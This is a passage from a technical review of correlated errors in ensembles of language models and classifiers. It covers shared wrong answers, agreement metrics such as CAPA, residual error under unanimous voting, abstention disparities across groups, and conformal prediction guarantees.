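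Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study how a student should weight several supervisors. Each supervisor's label, like the members' scores in the first section, is the sum of the truth, an error common to all supervisors and the supervisor's own error. Averaging the labels with weights that add up to 1 can shrink the supervisors' own errors, but it doesn't change the common one. The student may still filter out some of the common error, because it inherits only the errors it can represent. A supervisor with large errors can therefore be more useful than an accurate one, if the student can't represent most of those errors. Li and Cai prove that weighting supervisors by their own errors can make the student's avoidable error arbitrarily larger than it would be under the best weighting.

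They also show that unlabelled data can't always settle the choice. In their example, each input has three features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the student can use only u and z. One supervisor predicts 2u + z + v and the other predicts −2u + z − v. The truth is either ½u + v or its negative, −½u − v. The supervisors' predictions, and therefore their disagreements, are the same in both cases, so without correct labels no method can tell which case it faces, however many inputs it sees. But the best weight for the first supervisor is 5/8 in the first case and 3/8 in the second. A student trained on that supervisor alone does worse than the supervisor in the first case and better in the second.

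A small set of correct labels can be enough to choose the weights. In Li and Cai's theory, the number needed depends on how many differences between the supervisors' students remain unresolved, which is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors. It doesn't depend on the size of the student's representation. The theory covers students whose predictions are a linear function of their labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network. Even the best weights don't remove an error that all the supervisors share. In the example, both supervisors include z, which has nothing to do with the truth, so a student trained on any mixture of their labels learns z too.

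## How often do different language models give the same wrong answer?

Language models from different developers learn from similar text, so they may make the same mistakes. In the largest studies, when two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on one test and 60% on another, well above chance. All four models in a panel gave the same wrong answer on 0% to 14% of questions, depending on the test.

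### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions that both answer wrongly. It uses the published answers behind two leaderboards that rank models by test score, one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the other, HELM, from Stanford University.

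| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Same wrong option if both chose at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong option, measured average | 42.3% | 60.0% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

On HELM, disagreement would therefore flag about 40% of the questions that both members of an average pair get wrong.

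The random rate assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true of exam questions. Suppose 70% of the wrong answers to a question fall on one option, 20% on another and 10% on the last. If two models both get the question wrong independently, they choose the same option 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Much of the measured agreement could come from tempting options like these and not from the models' training, but an ensemble misses the error in either case.

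Kim and colleagues also looked for what makes some pairs of models match more often than others. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised the match rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. The match rate also rose with accuracy, especially when both models were accurate. For HELM, they estimate that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would match on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with about 52% for two models each one standard deviation less accurate. The corresponding estimates for the Hugging Face data are 45% and 39%.

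Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the models. An ensemble of the two would therefore be wrong on at least about 22% of the questions.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs by hand and found a correlation of about 0.65 between different models' deviations from the human ratings. They then simulated a market of 20 firms, each of which ranks applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviews the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if each firm ranked applicants at random. Some of that 20% may have been poor fits, so their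 rejections were not necessarily errors.

### A score that corrects for accuracy

Accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so raw agreement overstates how alike their mistakes are. Goel and colleagues, whose weak-to-strong experiments appear in the previous section, designed a metric that corrects for this, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

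CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E).

The observed agreement, A, is the average over all questions of

Σ p₁(o) p₂(o),

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and the sum runs over the question's options. It is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one according to its probabilities. The expected agreement is

E = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × (average of 1/(n − 1)),

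where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The product p̄₁p̄₂ is the chance that both are right. The rest is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and the maximum is 1.

Suppose two models are certain of every answer, and each is right on 80 of 100 four-option questions. Suppose also that both are right on 70, only one is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. E is then 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 0.653, and the score depends on how many of those last 10 questions get the same wrong answer from both models.

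| Joint errors with the same wrong answer | Observed agreement | CAPA | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Error consistency, an older metric, uses only whether each model is right, so it is the same in every row. CAPA rises as more wrong answers match. In the last row, disagreement would reveal none of the joint errors, yet CAPA stays well below 1 because the models still differ on 20 questions. CAPA measures overall similarity, so it can't replace a count of unanimous errors.

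CAPA also accounts for near-ties. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ, but their sampled answers would agree about 50% of the time. If one model gives the options 99% and 1% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices match, but their sampled answers would agree only about 51% of the time.

Goel and colleagues computed the score for 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard on two difficult tests, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group, so that related models from one company couldn't inflate the result. More accurate models gave more similar answers, both on each test and within individual subjects. Answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the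 trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

The floor can fall even as models become more similar, because better models make fewer errors. In an invented example, two weak models are each wrong on 50% of questions and both wrong on 30%. Their answers match in 40% of those joint errors, so they share a wrong answer on 12% of all questions. Two strong models are each wrong on 10% and both wrong on 6%, and their answers match in 75% of those joint errors, so they share a wrong answer on 4.5% of all questions. The strong pair has the lower floor, but a check for disagreement misses 45% of each strong model's errors, compared with 24% for each weak model.

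### Panels of 15 and 17 models

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions on Colombian law to 15 models, including newer ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models had no internet access. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

That figure may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM. If it is the share of failing models that chose each question's most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, and one that two models missed counts as at least 50%.

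A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. This is true for someone who already knows which model is best, but finding that out takes labelled questions. The vote beat the models' average accuracy of 74.6% by about ten points, and it beat 11 of the 15 models. A majority vote of 15 models with average accuracy and independent errors would have been right about 98% of the time.

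There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong, so a check for disagreement would have missed at most five of the vote's 48 errors. But it would also have flagged many questions, because all 15 models were right on only 95 and at least one dissented on most of the rest. This was partly because the panel included models as weak as Command R, which was right on 57.7% of questions.

The 17 vision-language models in *Hidden Clones* show a similar pattern on VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs. All 17 were right on 41.6% of the questions and all were wrong on 1.1%, so unanimous agreement on a wrong answer was rare. On another 2.5%, the best model was right but the majority was wrong. Five of the models came from the Qwen2.5-VL family, whose shared errors could sway the vote. A vote weighted by accuracy beat the best single model by only 0.4 points.

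*Hidden Clones* puts the effective number of independent voters at 2.86 on this test, and at 2.5 to 3.6 across three tests. It uses the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the correlation matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. If every pair of models had an error correlation of 0.55, which is about the average for these models, this ratio would be 2.9, but the formula in the second section would give 1.73. Published counts of effective voters are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula.

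### Measured floors on seven tests

Liu counted how often all four models in the panel described in the first section gave the same wrong answer. The panel's consensus was its most common answer. Dividing the rate of these unanimous errors by the consensus error rate gives the share of the panel's errors that can't be detected by looking for disagreement.

| Test | Questions | Consensus wrong | Unanimous and wrong | Share of consensus errors |
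|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 1,319 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 52% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 1,000 | 54.2% | 14.3% | 26% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 26.6% | 4.0% | 15% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 4.4% | 0.4% | 9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 63.1% | 3.0% | 5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 30.0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 56.7% | 0% | 0% |

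Unanimous errors can be rare and still make up a large share of a panel's errors. On GSM8K the panel was rarely wrong, but its members all agreed in about half of those cases (roughly 18 of 36). On GPQA it was wrong most of the time, but its members usually gave different answers. Several of the counts are too small to support firm conclusions. The 0.4% on MATH-500 represents two questions, and finding no unanimous errors in 30 questions is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

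Liu inspected the six unanimous errors on GPQA. Two were grading artefacts. In one, the panel gave two pH values in a sentence, while the answer key listed only the numbers. In the other, the panel wrote "1, 2, and 4" and the key had "1, 2, 4". The other four are described below.

| Question | Panel's answer | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Enthalpy of formation of a compound | 1,900 kJ per mole | 11.44 kJ per gram |
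| What an absorption line of a given energy traces | An answer based on the 21 cm hydrogen line | Cold atomic gas between the stars |
| Revolutions of a particle in a synchrocyclotron | 2,500 | 3,536 |
| Product of a reaction that adds fluorine | The right compound, without its stereochemistry | The compound with its stereochemistry |

Liu attributes all four to a shared convention or habit of thought. The synchrocyclotron answers differ by a factor of √2, which is better explained by a different assumption in the set-up than by an arithmetic mistake. Liu says the two enthalpy figures are the same quantity in different units, so it is debatable whether that answer is an error. Leaving out only the two artefacts lowers the GPQA floor from 3.0% to 2.0%.

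These cases also cast doubt on the grading. Liu writes that the grader matched option letters on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, but a grader that compares letters wouldn't have trouble with "1, 2, and 4". If it compared the wording of free-text answers instead, it would have rejected many correct ones, which would explain why the panel's accuracies, 36.9% on GPQA and 45.8% on MMLU-Pro, look so low for these models. Even when Liu drew 12 answers per question from Qwen3-235B, the grader accepted at least one on only 53% of the GPQA questions and 49% of the MMLU-Pro questions.

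Such a grader could raise the floor by counting a correct unanimous answer as a shared error when the key used different words, or lower it by counting members as disagreeing when they worded the same wrong answer differently. The shares of 5% and 26% in the table are therefore provisional.

The mathematics answers also need to be graded again before anyone relies on the reported floors. Liu reports no unanimous errors among 530 pooled questions, but the 0.4% floor on MATH-500 implies two, as does the panel's 99.5% accuracy on the 85% of MATH-500 questions where it was unanimous. The pool seems to leave out one AIME set, since MATH-500 and both AIME sets together have 560 questions. It also leaves out GSM8K and OlympiadBench, where the table implies about 18 and 27 unanimous errors.

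### Shared errors in numerical estimates

Numerical estimates show whether models err in the same direction and by how much, while multiple-choice tests show only whether their wrong answers match. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate. They measured each error in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

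As in their study in the second section, most of the error came from the model's average error on the question, which all its answers share. This shared error accounted for a median of 90.6% of the variance. Combining thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

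Different models also tended to make errors in the same direction on the same questions. All 15 skewed their estimates toward about a million, so they overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Even after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed that tendency, the average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model.

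The members of each team first answered alone, then saw the others' answers and revised their own in two further rounds. This debate shrank the spread of answers within teams by 93% but changed the shared part of their error by a median of only 0.9%. Someone who used the spread as a warning of error would have trusted these teams much more after the debate, although they were almost as wrong as before.

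### Sampling one model repeatedly

Repeated answers from one model share more errors than answers from different models. Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between samples of the same model, 0.52 between models of the same family, and 0.47 between models of different families. On GSM8K and AIME 2025, however, errors were slightly more correlated between models of different families than between models of the same family.

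Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that repeated sampling can't reveal. They took a model's most likely answer and drew 15 more answers at random. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it. A wrong answer that the model gives only 95% of the time would still pass this test 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵).

One study tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples were much less common in larger models, but self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer, were about as common or slightly more common. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the total as model size increased, and resampling the model would not detect them.

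Tan and colleagues then compared ways of detecting errors in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They again used AUROC, which here measures how well a method ranks wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones, with 0.5 being chance. The ranges cover the four models and both sets of questions.

| Detection method | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
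| Spread of meanings across ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, combined with a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The poor scores in the first row follow largely from the definition of self-consistent errors. These errors have almost no spread, while some right answers have more, so judged by spread the errors look at least as safe as the right answers. The other methods don't measure spread, but their scores are lower too, so these errors are also harder to detect with those methods.

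Another model often doesn't repeat the error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This is compatible with the 60% on HELM because the two figures were measured differently. Kim and colleagues counted only cases in which both models were wrong, and their questions had just three wrong options. Tan and colleagues counted every question that the first model missed, including those that the larger Llama model got right, and allowed free-text answers.

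The last row of the table uses this difference between models, in four steps:

1. The first model answers the question.
2. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer, and the researchers record its internal activations.
3. A small classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, turns these activations into an error score. Another classifier does the same with the first model's activations.
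4. The final score is (1 − λ) × (first model's score) + λ × (verifier's score), with λ chosen on separate labelled data.

Using only Qwen2.5-7B's own activations gave a score of 0.825 on self-consistent errors in its answers to the science questions. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised the score to 0.836 if the verifier was another Qwen model and 0.845 if it was a Llama model. Using Llama 3.1 70B as the verifier raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, meaning that the first model's activations added nothing. The verifier's size mattered more than its family in this test. The method needs labelled answers for training and depends on the verifier not sharing the first model's error.

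### What can distort the measurements

When the answer key is wrong and every model is right, the result looks like a unanimous error. If this happened on 1% of a test's questions, it would add one percentage point to the measured floor. On GSM8K, where the floor is 1.4%, that would account for most of it. A wrong key can also hide a unanimous error if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

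Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the reference answers to their estimation questions as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so wrong reference answers don't explain most of the shared error on that test. In another of their tests, from the Science Olympiad, the reference answers give only the power of ten. If the true value is 8,000, the reference answer is 1,000, and every model that answers correctly appears to be 0.9 orders of magnitude too high.

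Some questions are unfair to every model. Manrique and colleagues found five questions that all 15 models missed. They attributed two of these errors to the correct answer being a "both" or "none" option, which models tend to avoid in favour of something concrete. Another question asked about a document missing from the prompt, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. A further question, which only one model got right, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Unanimous errors are usually few, so experts can check all of them by hand.

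Models may also prefer certain letters. Suppose option C is wrong, and two models that don't know the answer both choose it 60% of the time and each of the other two wrong options 20% of the time. They would match 44% of the time, compared with 33% if they guessed evenly among the wrong options. The baselines for both CAPA and Kim and colleagues' match rate assume even guessing, so both measures would count the extra matches as shared mistakes. Shuffling the options separately for each model and comparing the text of the chosen options would show how much of the agreement comes from letter preference.

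Shared random seeds can make samples agree, because the seed fixes the random choices used to sample an answer. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. Two independent samples match 50% of the time, but two samples with the same seed normally match every time, so the second adds no evidence. Shared prompts can have a similar effect. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the errors of two team members appeared to have a correlation of up to 0.65 beyond their shared error on the question, because some runs had used a different version of the prompt. Within a single run, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.03.

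Using a language model as the grader adds its errors to the measurement. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that match their own, and underrate more accurate ones. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's free-text answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, at 51% to 41%. A floor measured this way would leave out the errors that the judge shares with the panel. Giving the judge the reference answer avoids much of the problem. Tan and colleagues did this, checked 300 of the judge's verdicts by hand, and disagreed with one.

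## How much error remains on the inputs an ensemble agrees on?

Someone who accepts an ensemble's answers needs to know how often the accepted answers are wrong. That rate is the residual error. If the ensemble answers only when its members are unanimous,

residual error = shared-error floor / coverage,

where coverage is the share of inputs on which all members agree. The floor counts unanimous errors among all inputs, while the residual error counts them among the answered inputs only. An ensemble whose members seldom agree can therefore have a low floor and a high residual error.

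### Four members at 80% accuracy

Suppose four members are each right on 80% of questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, all four are right on 41.0% of questions (0.8⁴) and all four are wrong on 0.16% (0.2⁴). They agree on 41.1% of questions, and 0.4% of those answers are wrong.

Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.3 and follow the Beta distribution from the third section. All four members are right on 56.0% of questions and all four are wrong on 3.3%, so they agree on 59.3%, and 5.5% of those answers are wrong. The correlated members agree more often, so their ensemble might look better without labels, but their agreement is less reliable.

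Unanimity is the strictest of several possible rules. A risk-coverage curve plots the residual error against coverage as the rule gets stricter. With four voters the curve has three points. (If the ensemble must answer everything, a coin toss settles the two-to-two splits.)

| Answer when | Coverage, independent errors | Residual error | Coverage, correlation 0.3 | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
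| always | 100% | 10.4% | 100% | 16.4% |
| at least three agree | 85% | 3.2% | 88% | 11.7% |
| all four agree | 41% | 0.4% | 59% | 5.5% |

Coverage multiplied by residual error is the share of all inputs that the ensemble answers wrongly. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) calls this the generalized risk, and in the last row it equals the floor. Researchers often summarize a curve by the area under it, which is small when a system's errors fall mostly on the inputs it declines first.

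### Why the curve levels off

The curve for four voters ends at the last row because the vote is unanimous on every input accepted there. The ensemble could answer fewer questions only by declining some of these at random, which would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion. The correlated ensemble's residual error would therefore stay at 5.5% whether it answered 59% of questions or 5%.

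Averaged probabilities can rank the inputs on which all members agree, since members may agree with 70% or 99% confidence. Raising the confidence threshold reduces error as long as the unanimous errors have lower confidence than the right answers. But members that share a spurious feature or a systematic label error can be just as confident when they are wrong. In that case, the error rate still levels off above zero as the threshold rises, and it can increase if the wrong answers have higher confidence.

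*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides a selective classifier's shortfall into five parts: noise in the data, approximation error, ranking error, statistical noise and slack at deployment. Confident unanimous errors add to the ranking error because the confidence score places them among the right answers. Correcting overconfidence doesn't remove them. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant. With two classes, this changes the stated confidence but not the ranking.

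Adding members doesn't guarantee a lower residual error either, because it reduces coverage as well as the floor. The committee with a common cause in the section on wrong labels had a residual error of 10% with three members and 20% with a hundred.

### Residual error in language model panels

Liu reports the coverage and accuracy of the four-model panel whose floors appear in the previous section. The table converts accuracy into residual error.

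| Test | Error when answering everything | Coverage, all four agree | Residual error | Coverage, at least three agree | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.7% | 93.5% | 1.5% | 98.8% | 2.1% |
| MATH-500 | 4.4% | 85.0% | 0.5% | 94.2% | 1.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 26.6% | 53.4% | 7.5% | 71.8% | 11.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 33.3% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 0% | 40.0% | 0% |
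| GPQA | 63.1% | 13.1% | 23.1% | 31.3% | 30.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.2% | 48.0% | 29.8% | 77.7% | 44.1% |

The residual error on GPQA is three times that on OlympiadBench, although GPQA's floor is lower (3.0% against 4.0%), because the panel agreed on only 26 of GPQA's 198 questions. The grader marked six of those 26 answers wrong. Two of the six were the grading artefacts described earlier, and counting them as right lowers the residual error to about 15%. The doubts about grading also apply to the MMLU-Pro figures. The panel was unanimous on only 16 questions across the two AIME sets, so finding no errors there is compatible with a true error rate as high as 17%.

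For the medical exam questions in the first section, the residual error lay between those on OlympiadBench and GPQA.

Liu counted two computer programs as agreeing if they gave identical outputs on a shared set of test inputs, about 25 per problem. The panel was unanimous on 147 of 164 programming problems. On those problems, 95.2% of the programs passed the held-out tests, compared with 52.9% when the panel split. By these figures, about seven of the 15 failures came from problems on which all four programs agreed.

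Mixing models doesn't necessarily make agreement a better indicator of whether an answer is correct. On AIME 2024, panels of different models were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate than repeated samples of single models with the same average accuracy. But their level of agreement was worse at separating right consensus answers from wrong ones, by 0.10 to 0.13 in AUROC. The test has only 30 questions, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to measure a panel's residual error instead of inferring it from the panel's accuracy.

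### When two checking methods must agree

An ensemble can also consist of different methods for checking one answer. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, tested three such methods on 185 expert-level questions. A language model with web search answered every question, 83.8% of them correctly. Theoria rewrites the model's reasoning as small steps, and language-model judges check whether the justification for each step covers everything that changed in it. The other two methods each ask one strong model, either Claude Opus or OpenAI's Codex, to score the answer as a whole, and accept the 105 highest-scoring answers, the same number that Theoria accepted.

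| Accept an answer when | Coverage | Wrong among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Theoria accepts it | 56.8% | 9 of 105 (8.6%) |
| Opus accepts it | 56.8% | 8 of 105 (7.6%) |
| Codex accepts it | 56.8% | 7 of 105 (6.7%) |
| Theoria and Opus both accept it | 41.6% | 3 of 77 (3.9%) |
| Theoria and Codex both accept it | 46.5% | 4 of 86 (4.7%) |
| all three accept it | 36.2% | 2 of 67 (3.0%) |
| at least two accept it | 58.9% | 7 of 109 (6.4%) |

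Requiring Theoria and one other method to agree roughly halved Theoria's residual error, to between 4% and 5%, but lowered coverage by 10 to 15 points. The counts are small, and three errors in 77 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 11%, which overlaps with the range for Theoria alone. One of the paper's tables also lists nine errors for Theoria, while another lists eight.

The two errors that all three methods accepted may not both be real. Four language-model judges compared Theoria's answers with the answer key on the disputed questions and reached no consistent verdict on either of these two. If the key is right, two quite different ways of checking accepted the same wrong answers, perhaps because language models do all the checking.

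### Residual error in medical images

Sadib and colleagues trained five networks with different random seeds to classify ultrasound images of thyroid nodules. Their system sends an image to a radiologist if the networks' mutual information is above a threshold. Otherwise, it uses the averaged probability to suggest against biopsy, recommend biopsy, or, if the probability is in the middle, send the image to a radiologist.

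Of 5,000 images, the system sent 31.1% to a radiologist, recommended a biopsy for 60.0% and suggested no biopsy for 8.9%, or about 443 images. Fourteen of these 443 nodules were malignant, though all fourteen had passed the check for disagreement. The residual error was therefore 3.2% on the answer where a mistake is most dangerous.

That rate depends on how common cancer is among the images, and 71.5% of these nodules were malignant. Sadib and colleagues recalculated the results for other proportions of malignant nodules, keeping the rates within each class fixed. If 5% of nodules were malignant, 0.05% of the suggestions against biopsy would be wrong, but about 71% of the biopsy recommendations would be for benign nodules. A residual error rate measured on one population therefore doesn't apply to a population with a different share of malignant nodules, even if the networks perform the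 same on each class.

The system's thresholds were set on the first dataset, with the aim of letting the half of the images with the least disagreement past the first check. With the same thresholds on a second dataset from another source, the system sent 83.7% of the images to a radiologist. Much of the effect of the unfamiliar data was thus to reduce the number of images the system made suggestions for, which is safer than making more wrong suggestions. Its probabilities also became much less accurate, so the suggestions it still made deserve less trust.

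Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, averaged the probabilities of two networks that classify images of cervical cells as normal or abnormal. On 917 images, the pair made no errors on the 72.8% it was most confident about, compared with 18.3% for the better single network. The area under the risk-coverage curve fell by about half. But the pair missed more abnormal cells when it classified every image (14 against 10), and its probabilities were less accurate.

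The 72.8% is also an optimistic forecast. It marks the point just before the first error on these test images, and finding that point required the correct labels. A threshold chosen this way has zero errors on those images by construction, so the error rate above it on new images could be above zero.

### Groups for which abstention makes things worse

Residual error can be low overall but high in a minority group. In the invented example below, four members vote on questions with two possible answers. The members err independently within each group, but each is usually wrong on the minority group, perhaps because a spurious feature favors the wrong answer there.

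| | Share of inputs | Error of one member | Coverage when unanimous | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 95% | 10% | 66% | 0.02% |
| Minority group | 5% | 60% | 16% | 84% |
| All inputs | 100% | 12.5% | 63% | 1.0% |

Requiring unanimity lowers the overall error from 12.5% to 1.0% but raises the minority group's error from 60% to 84%. When members are wrong more often than right, their unanimous answers are wrong even more often.

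In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found the same reversal in trained networks on one of five datasets, and a widening gap between groups on others. Each dataset had a spurious feature, and the groups were defined by the correct label together with that feature, such as waterbirds on land. The confidence scores came from single networks, with or without dropout, rather than from votes among separately trained networks.

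The reversal occurred on CelebA, a set of face photographs in which the task was to recognise hair colour and gender was the spurious feature. Accuracy on the worst group fell as the network classified fewer images. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group gained less than the others. When the network went from answering everything to answering half, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% on the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% on the worst. The worst group's error rate went from 1.5 times that of the second-worst group to five times.

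Jones and colleagues explain this by the distribution of margins. A prediction's margin is its confidence, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. The threshold removes predictions with margins near zero. For a broad class of symmetric distributions, they prove that a stricter threshold steadily raises accuracy if accuracy is at least 50% before any predictions are removed, and steadily lowers it otherwise. The worst groups had many confident errors, with margins far below zero, which only a very strict threshold would remove.

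Another comparison keeps the same number of right and wrong answers at each threshold but spreads them across groups at random. The real networks did worse than this comparison on the worst group. In the chest X-ray data, one group was patients with fluid around the lung but no chest tube, who may not have been treated yet.

Training to minimise the loss on the worst group largely fixed the problem by making accuracy and confidence similar across groups. However, this method requires knowing each training example's group, and small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays.

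Groups can also differ in how often a system answers their images. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three pretrained vision-language models on Waterbirds, with a threshold meant to answer 80% of the images. When the confidence score was the gap between the two most likely classes, coverage of the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall figure. Using the highest class score instead cut this shortfall to 4 to 6 points but raised the error on the answered images by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 categories in six settings, the same change raised the error in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. A score that makes coverage more even on one dataset can therefore be the worse choice on another.

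Similar gaps appear between demographic groups. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), an income classifier that declined its uncertain cases still missed positive cases at rates that differed by up to 40 percentage points between groups. The gap was widest between white men and black women. When the classifier also declined predictions at high risk of unfairness, the gap halved.

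Models sometimes abstain at similar rates across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), which studies models that track what students know, reports that the models declined 19 to 22% of cases in every gender group, though the rate rose with the students' age. The study did not compare how often the models were wrong when they answered. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that passing more of a group's cases to a person, such as a judge deciding a sentence, may help or harm that group, depending on how good the person's unaided judgment is.

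### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a method that turns any model's output into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. It works as follows for a tolerated error rate α:

1. Take n labelled examples that the model didn't train on. Give each a score, for instance one minus the averaged probability that the ensemble assigned to the right answer.
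2. Sort the scores and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new input, score every possible answer in the same way and report all those at or below the threshold.

With 99 labelled examples and an allowed error rate of α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new input comes from the same source as the 99 examples, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it falls at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is bad, as long as the 100 examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint probabilities.

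The guarantee holds on average over inputs. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, so the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 40%. If every member gives a wrong answer 99% probability, the set contains only that answer, just as it would if the answer were right. Such errors can make up part of the 10% that the guarantee allows.

The guarantee also doesn't apply specifically to the inputs with a single reported answer. Suppose a method is given 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. It reports both answers on 500, which always includes the right one, and a single answer on the other 500, of which 100 are wrong. The reported sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but 20% of the single answers are wrong.

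*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) addresses that gap by controlling the average risk among the inputs a system accepts. In its experiments, the measured risk stayed just under a 10% target. Controlling the average is useful, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. For the correlated ensemble with a residual error of 5.5%, reporting the agreed answer every time would meet a 10% target. If the vote is the only score, meeting a 1% target would require reporting both answers on every agreed input, which gives the user no information.

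### Checking a random sample of agreed answers

Residual error can be estimated directly by drawing agreed inputs at random and finding out the right answers. If the true residual error is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if 300 checks turn up no errors, the residual error is below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, zero errors in n checks give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n.

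| Checks | Errors found | Upper limit on residual error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The method doesn't depend on how many members the ensemble has, why they agree or how correlated their errors are. Multiplying the limit by coverage gives a limit on the floor. For example, if an ensemble agrees on 59% of inputs and 300 checks find no errors, the upper limit on the floor is about 0.6%.

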